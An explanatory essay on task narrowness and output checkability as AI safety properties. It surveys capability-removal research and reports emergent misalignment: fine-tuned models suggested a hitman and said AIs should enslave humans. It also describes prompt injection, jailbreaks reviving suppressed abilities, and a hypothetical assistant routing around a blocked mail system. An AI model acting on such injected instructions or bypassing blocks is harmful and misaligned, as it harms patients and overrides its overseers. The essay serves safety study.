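# Task narrowness and output checkability as safety properties of AI models

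## One architecture, two kinds of product

Task narrowness and output checkability may make an AI model safer to use. A narrow model performs one function, such as translating text. Its output is checkable if someone can reliably tell a right output from a wrong one with little effort and without redoing the task. The usual contrast is with a general assistant, which developers train to follow arbitrary instructions and often connect to tools such as email or search. Translators and assistants now often have the same architecture, and sometimes one is a modified copy of the other, even though the translator seems obviously safer.

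That machine is the transformer, a design for neural networks. A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training. For each word, a transformer works out how much weight to give every other word in the passage and mixes in information accordingly. It writes its output one piece at a time, choosing each piece based partly on what it has already written. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and tested it mainly on translation, training on about 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French ones. Their larger model scored 28.4 for German and 41.8 for French on BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations, and beat the earlier systems in both languages. They also tested the design on parsing the grammar of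 English sentences.

Nine years later, products that do almost anything with text use the same design. NVIDIA (2026) lists Google's Gemma 4 as a transformer and recommends it for assistants, coding copilots and agents that call other software. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists general assistants, a live translator, a transcriber and robot controllers under the name Gemini. An architecture determines how information moves through the network, but what the network has learned and what other software does with its output vary from product to product. Knowing that a product uses a transformer is therefore not enough to judge how risky it is.

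### From predicting text to following instructions

Developers build modern language models in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this in unusual detail, because the developers released the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. About 76 percent came from ordinary web pages, and most of the rest from academic documents and computer code. Two shorter stages followed, one weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering and the other toward long documents. The result is a base model, a network that has learned only to predict text. Base models are now a little less distinct from finished ones. The Olmo developers, for example, deliberately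 put some instruction data into the middle stage to prepare the model for later training. Making the base model took over 90 percent of the total computing.

A base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well have produced similar phrases instead of an explanation. This is reasonable for a text predictor, because a request like that on a web page may well be part of a list of similar ones.

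The remedy is fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. When the examples teach the model to do what its input asks, the process is called instruction tuning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI did this to GPT-3, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to requests, and GPT-3 trained on these demonstrations. The set held about 13,000 prompts.
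2. Contractors ranked several model outputs for the same request, over about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to predict which output people would prefer.
3. The first model practiced on about 31,000 more prompts, and the reward model's scores steered its parameters toward outputs people would like.

The resulting model, InstructGPT, had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in this fine-tuning. Yet the contractors preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

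Instruction tuning uses far less computing and data than pretraining. OpenAI put the amount at under 2 percent of pretraining's, and argued in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the process mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already had. The share is still small in newer models. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for all training after the base model, less than 1 percent of the total.

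The same small amount of extra training can also specialize a model for a single task. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes a translator made by fine-tuning Gemma 3, a general model, on translations. The result is intended for translation, but it started with everything Gemma 3 had learned, whereas the 2017 translator was trained from scratch on sentence pairs alone. Both turn English into German, so they look alike to a user, though they have learned very different things.

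Making a model more general can improve it at some narrow jobs and worsen it at others. Some requests to InstructGPT were for tasks such as summarizing, where the output should contain only information from the input. On these tasks, Ouyang and colleagues found that instruction tuning roughly halved the rate of made-up information, known as hallucination, from 41 percent of outputs for GPT-3 to 21 percent for InstructGPT. But the tuning made performance worse on a standard French-to-English translation test, until the researchers mixed some of the original pretraining text back in.

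### Where a limit can sit

A model can be narrow in three different places.

The first is what it has learned. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, give several reasons why this might matter for safety. A model with fewer skills may lack the dangerous ones, such as knowledge useful for building biological weapons. Its workings may be easier to understand and its properties easier to verify. A specialized model would also lack the wide range of skills needed to operate autonomously in the world. They offer these as possibilities, and point out that most specialized models today are fine-tuned general ones. Models limited in what they have learned are therefore rarer than specialized products.

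The interface can also limit what users can ask of a model and what they get back. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it built Gemini 3.5 Live Translate on Gemini 3 Pro, a general model. But developers who use the translator send it speech and receive translated speech with a transcript. They have no supported way to make it search the web or run code.

The remaining place is the reach of the output, meaning what it can set in motion before a person steps in. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Live translate* page also lists function calling as unsupported. Function calling lets a model's output trigger other software, so without it a translation has no effect until somebody acts on it. Reach has little to do with how much a model knows. A small model that only turns plain English into database commands has very narrow skills and a very narrow interface, but if the surrounding software runs each command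 automatically, one bad output can delete every record a hospital or bank has.

These limits also differ in how easy they are to remove. The vendor can change an interface limit with a setting, and anyone can write a new interface for a model whose parameters are free to download. Adding an ability that the network never learned takes further training.

Checkability is a separate property. It depends on the task and on who or what is available to check the output, so the same model can produce some answers that are easy to check and others that are nearly impossible to check. The table gives an example of each combination.

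| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow system** | A program that searches for mathematical proofs in a formal language. A simple proof checker verifies every step. | A medical risk score that gives a patient a 20 percent chance of a stroke within ten years. |
| **General assistant** | A request for the prime factors of a large number. Anyone can multiply them and compare. | A request for advice on whether two companies should merge. |

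The risk score shows that a narrow model's output can be hard to check. The model outputs only one kind of number, but a single patient's outcome can't show whether that number was right. A patient with a score of 20 percent may have a stroke even if the score was right, or avoid one even if the score was far too high. Checking the scores takes records of many patients over many years, and even those can only show whether the scores are accurate for groups, not for a single patient. By contrast, when an assistant factors a number, its answer can be checked by multiplication, however much the assistant also knows about medicine and law.

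Narrowness can still make outputs easier to check in practice. A developer who knows that every output will be a German sentence can build a checker for German sentences, but nobody can build one checker for everything a general assistant might produce.

Translation falls somewhere between the two columns, because someone fluent in both languages can compare the texts, but the person who needs the translation lacks that fluency.

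### Four sources of harm

Whether limits like these lower risk depends on where the harm comes from. Four sources need separate treatment.

Ordinary error is the plainest. The system gets the job wrong, and nobody wanted it to.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides an instruction in the material a system is processing, and the system follows it instead of doing its real task. The attacker doesn't need access to the system itself, only a way to get text into that material.

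A task can also be harmful in itself. In such cases the system does exactly what its user asks, and does it well, but the result causes damage, as when it accurately translates a fraudster's letter.

Finally, training may lead a system to pursue goals its developers did not intend, even when its input is harmless and its user is honest.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind sort the dangers of advanced AI in a similar way. Their "mistakes" correspond to ordinary error. Their "misalignment", in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, covers the unintended goals. Their "misuse", in which a user deliberately uses the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, covers most harmful tasks, but not those the developer built the system to perform. Prompt injection fits none of these definitions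 neatly, since the attacker is often a third party and the user a victim. They add a fourth category, structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, and which no change to a single system would have prevented. They also warn that real incidents often mix several of these categories.

Treating different sources of harm as one makes it impossible to settle the comparison between translators and assistants, because a limit that blocks one source may not affect another. For example, a checker that catches mistranslations won't flag a faithful translation of a scam.

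### A hospital with two options

Suppose a hospital wants to send a child home with written instructions in the parents' language. A nurse could paste the English text into a dedicated translation tool, choose Vietnamese and get Vietnamese text back. Or the nurse could ask a general assistant, which can also read patient records and send email, to translate the instructions and send them to the family.

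Seattle Children's Hospital faced a simpler version of this choice, without the records and the email. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital compared a dedicated Microsoft translation model with a general language model. In a small trial, the hospital's language staff preferred the dedicated model's output. Its informatics leaders also strongly preferred the dedicated model because they feared a general model would hallucinate.

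That choice did not eliminate ordinary errors. The researchers had professional translators grade 148 passages without knowing whether a person or the machine had translated them. In Spanish, errors that could affect care appeared in 7 percent of the machine's passages and 7 percent of the human translators'. In Somali, they appeared in 92 percent of the machine's passages and 13 percent of the humans'. One error turned a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, into a test tube. Another turned the changes in sensation that patients should expect after surgery into "changes in poetry".

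*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared two general assistants, ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, with Google Translate, using the versions available in September 2024. Overall scores did not differ significantly. Reviewers found five potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate and none from ChatGPT-4, so the difference did not follow product type. The evidence is thin because the study tested only four short texts in three languages, and models have improved a great deal since.

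In the imagined hospital, the assistant's extra access could raise or lower the error rate. It might use the child's record to interpret an ambiguous abbreviation correctly. It might also open the wrong child's record or add advice that no doctor gave. Or it might send a perfect translation to the wrong family, which the dedicated translator has no way to do.

The assistant also requires more checking. Martos and colleagues note that US rules require human review of machine-translated medical documents when accuracy is essential. A reviewer checks the dedicated translator's work by comparing two texts, but for the assistant would also need to see, before the email went out, which records it had opened and what it was sending to whom.

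Suppose the nurse's text includes a passage copied from an outside letter, and someone has planted a hostile instruction in it to forward the child's record to a certain address. The dedicated translator may translate the instruction into Vietnamese like any other sentence. If it is a fine-tuned general model, it may instead try to follow the instruction and return something other than a translation. Either way, it can't forward the record because, unlike the assistant, it has neither the record nor a way to send it.

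A dishonest employee might want to bill immigrant families for treatment they never had. Both the translator and the assistant could translate the billing letter, but the assistant could also write it, pick out the families and send it to them. On the other hand, developers train assistants to refuse some requests, whereas a translator is meant to translate whatever it receives. OpenAI acknowledged early on that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse. It proposed having models refuse certain instructions, which it called an open research problem.

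The assistant has more room to act on an unintended goal, because it works through several steps and has some choice about how. If the hospital's mail system blocks the message, an assistant trained too hard toward finishing jobs might look for another way to send it. The dedicated translator takes in one text and returns another, and then the job is over. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) treats translation as a safe service even at superhuman ability, partly for this reason. But translators can learn the wrong aim as well. TranslateGemma's training relied partly on automatic scores of translation quality, and a model trained this way might learn to produce translations that score well even when they are inaccurate.

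The two options differ in what the systems have learned, what the nurse can ask, and what the output can affect. If the assistant sent a record to a stranger, the cause might be its general training, the email connection, or the combination. The hospital could separate these factors by giving its staff the same assistant without access to records or email, behind a page that accepts only text for translation. That system would have general abilities, a narrow interface and almost no reach.

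## How a model is made narrow, and which abilities remain

Developers can try to limit the model itself instead of restricting an assistant's interface. They can train a new model on one task, fine-tune a general one, have a small model imitate a large one, delete parts of a network, leave material out of the training data, or train a finished model to lose an ability.

The resulting models may look alike in use and still differ in what they could do. An ability is absent if nothing in the model's parameters supports it, and undisplayed if the parameters still support it but the model doesn't normally show it. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two, because the model fails the same questions in either case. Researchers therefore use relearning tests, in which they train the model further on the missing material and measure how much training it needs before it does well. A model with an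 undisplayed ability needs much less than one that never had the ability.

Proud and Fram (2026) point out in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that someone with enough computing power can always train a new model from scratch, so a narrow model's lack of an ability is best judged by whether teaching it that ability costs about as much as teaching a model that never had it. This matters most when the parameters are free to download, because anyone can then train the model further. It also matters for a model that runs on the vendor's computers, since a cleverly worded request (a jailbreak) can sometimes bring out an ability that the developers trained the model not to show.

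### Training from scratch on one task

The most direct way to make a model narrow is to train it from random parameters on examples of a single task. The 2017 transformer learned translation this way. No other abilities need to be removed, because the model was trained on nothing else.

Some narrow skills may be hard to learn without other skills. Michaud and colleagues studied this with an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity. Each input is a row of zeros and ones, of which the first few are switches and the rest are data. Each switch goes with a few fixed data positions, which the network has to learn from examples. If one switch is on, the network must output the parity of that switch's positions, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. If several switches are on, it must output the parity of all their positions together.

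Suppose switch A selects positions 1, 4 and 8, switch B selects positions 2, 5 and 9, and the data are 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 1. With only A on, the selected digits are 1, 1 and 1, so the answer is odd. With only B on, they are 0, 0 and 1, so the answer is odd again. With both on, the selected digits include four ones, so the answer is even. A network that can already solve A and B separately could get the last answer without counting the ones, since two odd numbers add up to an even one.

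The main experiment used four switches. Each had four positions scattered among 64, so the hard task, with every switch on, depended on 16 positions. When the training mix included the four easy tasks and the hard one, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard task within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When the researchers trained on the hard task alone, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples.

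The likely explanation is that the early neurons compute the four small parities and later ones combine them, so the network never has to learn a pattern across 16 positions at once. Consistent with this, networks with two hidden layers learned the hard task much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more often (27 of 40 compared with 19 of 40).

If real skills build on one another in the same way, developers may have to teach a model many other things before it can do its one job well. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and say they don't know whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. They note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a large body of text. The 2017 translator is another counterexample.

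In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) also tried training from random parameters on the examples they used to specialize existing language models. The result scored close to 0 percent because it never learned to produce ordinary language. Their medical set held only about 52,000 instructions, though, so this mostly shows that a small specialist dataset is not enough to teach a model language. A much larger body of medical text might have been enough.

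### Fine-tuning a general model

Fine-tuning avoids this problem by starting from a model that can already use language and do many other things. TranslateGemma is one example. The training makes good outputs on the chosen task more likely, but it isn't designed to remove other abilities.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who wrote that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities largely unchanged. Further training on a task that uses those abilities can revive them with few examples.

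Sasaki and colleagues provide some evidence that models fine-tuned for medicine can still answer questions far outside it. They fine-tuned four small assistants on medical instructions, then asked them harmful questions unrelated to that training. All four gave harmful answers more often than before, which suggests that their earlier training to refuse had weakened. For the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, the rate rose from 2 to 9 percent on one set of plain questions, and from 18 to 60 percent on the same questions reworded as jailbreaks. A fine-tuned model may also still obey instructions in its input, and fine-tuning can change its behavior outside the task in other ways.

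### Distillation

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate an existing one (the teacher). At each point in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. The sum is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

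The student's abilities depend on which texts the developers use and which parameters the student starts from. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed how much the starting parameters matter. They trained one small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a teacher on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the teacher's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. A third model started from random parameters and learned to match the same teacher.

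All three models now handled Korean equally badly. But when trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model regained it far faster than the other two. The model with the random start learned Korean at about the same pace as the teacher, which had never seen any. A second experiment, in which the missing ability was multiplication and division, had the same result. Since the models' outputs had been nearly the same before this training, no test of outputs alone would have revealed which one still had Korean in its parameters.

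A student that starts from random parameters and imitates its teacher on one task has little opportunity to pick up the teacher's other abilities, but it is expensive to train. Pretraining the student can improve the results considerably, though it also gives the student general abilities of its own.

### Pruning

Pruning deletes parts of a trained network, such as neurons, and aims to keep only the parts the task needs.

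To choose the parts, Michaud and colleagues gave each neuron a score based on the network's loss, a number that is higher the worse its outputs are:

score = | average loss with the neuron − average loss without it |

They scored each neuron by how much removing it changed the loss, measured only on the task they wanted to keep, then deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first. Removing every neuron in turn takes too long in a large model, so for large models they estimated the scores from a single measurement. They multiplied each of a neuron's parameters by the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter, then took the absolute value of the sum. This predicts how much deleting the neuron would change the loss if the slopes stayed constant as its parameters went to zero.

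Such a procedure would work well if each skill had its own neurons. To test this, the researchers trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks and tried to keep the hard task of one family while removing the hard task of the other. Accuracy on the wanted task fell quickly as they pruned, but 1,000 steps of further training restored it. That was too little training to learn the task from scratch, so part of what the network had learned must have survived. But the unwanted task often partly came back too, even when they had pruned as much as they could while still being able to recover the wanted one. The two skills were entangled, meaning that they depended on overlapping sets of neurons. The degree of entanglement varied between networks, and in some of them pruning did remove the unwanted skill.

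The researchers could loosen this entanglement by training the network some more on the wanted task with an extra penalty, called the group lasso:

penalty = sum over all neurons of √(sum of the squares of that neuron's parameters)

A neuron with parameters 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the penalty. Setting the 3 to zero reduces this only to 4, but setting the 4 to zero as well reduces it to 0. The penalty therefore favors setting all the parameters of some neurons to zero over slightly shrinking the parameters of many. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune more heavily without losing the wanted task, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning.

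The next experiments used more natural tasks. For images of handwritten digits, the goal was a small network that recognized only even digits, with 97 percent accuracy. Pruning a general digit network took fewer examples to reach a given size than distillation or training from scratch, and it produced smaller networks than either of those methods reliably could.

For language, the researchers pruned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to keep only its ability to predict Python code. The loss rose quickly as they deleted neurons, but a little further training on Python brought it back down. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models did better than models trained from scratch and students distilled from a larger Llama. This comparison assumes that the general model already exists. The researchers call the result tentative because they did not tune the training settings for each model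 size.

Michaud and colleagues' most awkward finding for narrow AI is that deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores, once both models had some further training. Llama apparently has no separate set of "Python" neurons, or at least none that can be found with this score. If so, there is little reason to expect pruning for Python to remove French or chemistry in particular. They tested the pruned digit and language models only on the tasks they wanted to keep. They acknowledge this gap, and also that their pruning strategy is simple and a more sophisticated one might separate skills better.

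Newer ways of locating knowledge have not clearly solved this problem. Proud and Fram tried four, and none clearly beat edits that ignored location. With one method, they could lower a model's accuracy on questions about film directors only from 90 percent to between 66 and 70 percent before its answers about other films got worse. With another, edits to randomly chosen places sometimes withstood retraining too, so they could not credit the locating step for the edits' durability.

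Michaud and colleagues connect the problem to an open question about what intelligence in these models consists of. If a general model is a large collection of separate mechanisms for separate tasks, it should be possible to copy out the few that one task needs. If the model instead relies mostly on a single general method, a narrow model as capable as a general one may be hard to build.

### Filtering the pretraining data

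Developers can avoid having to remove an ability later by keeping the relevant text out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest.

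On questions without answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not drop. The researchers next tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models given safeguards after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of unwanted material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not undo the effects of filtering.

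O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run more. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good training material. The research dataset they used, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make.

The filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. So filtering removes knowledge, but not the ability to use it when it comes from elsewhere, such as a search tool. Filtering also seems to work less well against tendencies than against facts. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models did not reliably resist attempts to make them toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because being rude doesn't require precise knowledge the way virology does.

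Another weakness of dropping whole documents is that models can learn from stray phrases in the documents that remain. The developers of GPT-2 trained it on English pages, but it picked up some basic French from such phrases. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and aimed to keep them from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology.

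The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth as much computing. With document filtering, the equivalent ordinary model needed about one-thirtieth as much. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one answered a question about bone cysts by calling them "a type of bacteria". They scored slightly lower than ordinary models on biology and no worse in other subjects.

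Rathi and Radford compared this with unlearning, further training meant to remove an ability from a finished model. They used RMU, a well-known method that pushes the model's internal signals for unwanted text toward a random pattern and tries to leave those for other text alone. At the largest size, the unlearned model needed about one-thirteenth as much medical text as the token-filtered one to catch up with an ordinary model, and the gap grew with model size.

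However, all these models are still general, since each lacks one subject but can do everything else that models of its size can do. To make a translation-only model by filtering, a developer would have to remove nearly all training data unrelated to translation. That amounts to training from scratch on one task and carries the same risk of losing something the task depends on.

### Confining an ability to one part of the network

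Filters make mistakes, and labeling billions of documents accurately is expensive. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that tolerates some errors by controlling which training examples can change which parts of the network. Developers can then delete the part that has learned the unwanted material.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed an improved version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology:

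1. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology.
2. When the model trained on an article labeled as biology, they let only the reserved parts change.
3. When it trained on some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
4. They let the remaining articles, which might contain unlabeled biology, change the whole network.
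5. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

Unlabeled biology mostly ends up in the reserved parts too, because those parts are already the most involved in processing it. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. When they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled, the finished model retained only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 1 million tokens.

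They then retrained the Wikipedia models on biology until each matched an ordinary model that had seen every article.

| How the researchers limited biology | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

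Selective gradient masking was as robust as the strictest filter, without losing knowledge of medicine and chemistry. It made training about 5 percent less efficient. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. They expect the method, like data filtering, to be weak when the missing facts are supplied in the input.

### Unlearning

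Unlearning is attractive because it works on existing models and takes much less compute than pretraining. Most versions need a list of what to remove, but Sasaki and colleagues specified only what to keep, which makes their method the closest to a recipe for a narrow model.

They had a general assistant generate a wide variety of text, then trained it to give every possible next token nearly equal probability on that text. At the same time, they fine-tuned it on medical instructions. Software around the model detected the nearly random outputs and replaced them with a fixed refusal.

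The resulting models answered medical questions about as well as models that had received only the fine-tuning, and they almost never gave harmful answers, even to jailbreaks. They seemed to have lost much of their other ability. One model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71 percent to below 1 percent. Its score on an easy science test, where guessing would give about 25 percent, fell from 76 percent to 48 percent. It stayed above chance partly because some of the questions were close to medicine.

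The researchers then trained one of the medical models on just 400 examples of general instructions, and it gave harmful answers to about 40 percent of the attacks. They conclude that their method suppresses abilities without fully erasing them, and recommend it only where nobody will train the model further.

Proud and Fram found similar problems when they tried to remove facts and programming skills from models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained a model to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 in the test. But when they showed it candidate answers one at a time and asked whether each was correct, it picked the right answer about 91 percent of the time when that answer was among the candidates. This would not have helped an attacker much, because the weaker model that supplied the candidates was already right about as often. Still, a refusal is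 weak evidence that the fact is gone. After deep edits with RMU, the models also became worse at completing sentences with the right fact but still recognized it every time.

Removing a skill was no easier. The researchers tried to remove the ability to write Perl, a programming language, and graded the models by running their programs. Editing one layer reduced the skill gradually and left other languages mostly intact, but eight examples restored at least half of the lost skill. Edits to all 36 layers were hard to control. In one run, the share of solved problems dropped from 46 to 11 percent within six training steps. In others, the models lost their ability in a related language before their Perl ability had fallen far enough.

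Proud and Fram also found that storing a model at lower numerical precision can undo part of the edit. Rounding can erase a change smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4 percent of a parameter's value. Developers often release models at lower precision than they use in training, so a released model might retain more of the removed ability than the version they tested.

Das and Roy (2026) report better results in *Where, What, and How to Forget*. Their method finds the components that matter most for an ability and edits those. It slowed the recovery of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity skills in three models, although enough further training still partly restored them. It also preserved more general ability than edits to the whole network. Das and Roy found that the hazardous skills depended on a limited set of components. This fits poorly with the failures of the locating methods that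 Proud and Fram tried, but the two teams used different methods and studied mostly different abilities, so both could be right.

The most durable version of unlearning adds distillation. Lee and colleagues first unlearned an ability in the ordinary way and then trained a student with random parameters to imitate the result. The student copied the behavior and left most of the hidden ability behind. To save computing, they also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

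starting parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random noise

The parameter α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. Higher values of α made relearning slower, but the damage then took more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent as much compute. The researchers had to label only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

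Those results come from small models and simple abilities. With a version of Google's Gemma and questions related to weapons, the method still slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5 percent. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015 percent of Gemma's pretraining data.

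### Which routes remove an ability

The best predictor of whether an ability is absent is whether the model's final parameters ever supported it. Training from scratch on one task and careful data filtering both produce models that lack the excluded abilities. Distillation into a student with random parameters does too, if the teacher doesn't display those abilities or the training texts don't call on them. Selective gradient masking comes close to this result in small models, although the network has the ability until the developers delete the part that holds it.

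After fine-tuning or ordinary unlearning, a model still has most of its abilities but doesn't display them. Pruning can remove a skill from a small network trained on an artificial task, but a pruned language model should be tested before anyone assumes it has lost its other abilities.

Narrowness is hard to use as a safety property because the methods that leave a model truly lacking an ability either require expensive training or, like filtering the training data, usually produce a model that is still general. Fine-tuning, the usual method, is cheap and works well. But a vendor who calls a fine-tuned model a translator is describing what it normally does, and would need evidence from relearning tests to claim that it can't do anything else.

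How much this matters depends on who has access to the model. If a hospital uses a translation model that runs on the vendor's computers, patients and outside attackers can't retrain it. The only way they can bring out abilities it doesn't normally show is through the text they get it to process.

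## What narrow training does to behavior outside the task

Fine-tuning a model for one task can also change its behavior on tasks the training never covered. The change can appear in answers to ordinary questions, without an attacker trying to elicit it. Researchers have found that some effects spread surprisingly far and others hardly spread at all.

### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case, reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and responses. The requests never mentioned security, but every response was code with an undisclosed security flaw. For example, when a user asked for a function that copies a file, the code also gave everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

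As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. About 20 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The model suggested a hitman to a user who'd had enough of their husband, and it said that AIs should enslave humans. The rate rose to about 50 percent with the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models almost never gave such answers. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

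To find out which feature of the data caused it, they trained comparison models on three other sets:

- similar requests answered with secure code
- examples that taught the model not to refuse harmful requests
- the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security

None of these had a similar effect. The last set used the same flawed code, so the flaws alone can't explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply, because an assistant that gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user seems to wish that user harm.

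The models trained not to refuse complied with harmful requests but rarely offered harm unprompted. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones, so a safety test made up only of harmful requests could miss emergent misalignment.

Narrow training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. The same team had GPT-4o continue number sequences under an instruction to be evil, deleted the instruction, and trained a fresh copy on the sequences, which often included numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. That copy also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the researchers worded questions to resemble the training data. Other teams got misalignment rates of up to 40 percent by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports.

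### Why it might happen, and how often it does

Training favors any change that makes the example responses more likely. A model trained on insecure code could fit its examples by learning something narrow, such as to write code that leaves files unprotected, or something broad, such as to write the way a malicious assistant would.

Some evidence from inside the models supports the view that narrow training changes a model broadly. Betley and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found an internal feature they called a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares the attention heads of separately fine-tuned models. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that weigh the words of a passage against each other. Of the five head locations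 that contributed most to misalignment, three were the same in every model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example, so the broad change may be easier for training to produce than a narrow one.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists several replications with weak results. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and mainly at the largest sizes. Dickson found misalignment rates well under 1 percent, though still about ten times as high as before the fine-tuning. In Dickson's models, the educational version of the insecure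 code also raised misalignment, which weakens the argument that the intent behind the code matters.

Measurement explains part of the disagreement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies copied the original method, whose results depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cutoffs for harm. A model that has merely become less capable can also look misaligned. When they tracked eight kinds of bad behavior separately across 8 models and 13 training sets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training on good examples reversed the effect, but most of that rapid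 recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

The effect is real, but a rate such as 20 percent comes from one model, one dataset and eight questions. It doesn't measure how likely an ordinary fine-tuned product is to become hostile.

### Task training and refusals

Training on harmless data can have the milder side effect of weakening a model's refusals. *Multitask Mayhem* (Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned three assistants on 1,000 harmless examples of a single task: summarization, code, translation or classification. Each model then received 205 harmful requests of four types. The translation and classification requests came largely from collections of hateful or stereotyped sentences.

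The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered before and after fine-tuning on French-to-English translation.

| Harmful request | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a text | 0 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Write code | 12 → 6 | 8 → 0 | 39 → 25 |
| Translate | 92 → 92 | 14 → 8 | 29 → 98 |
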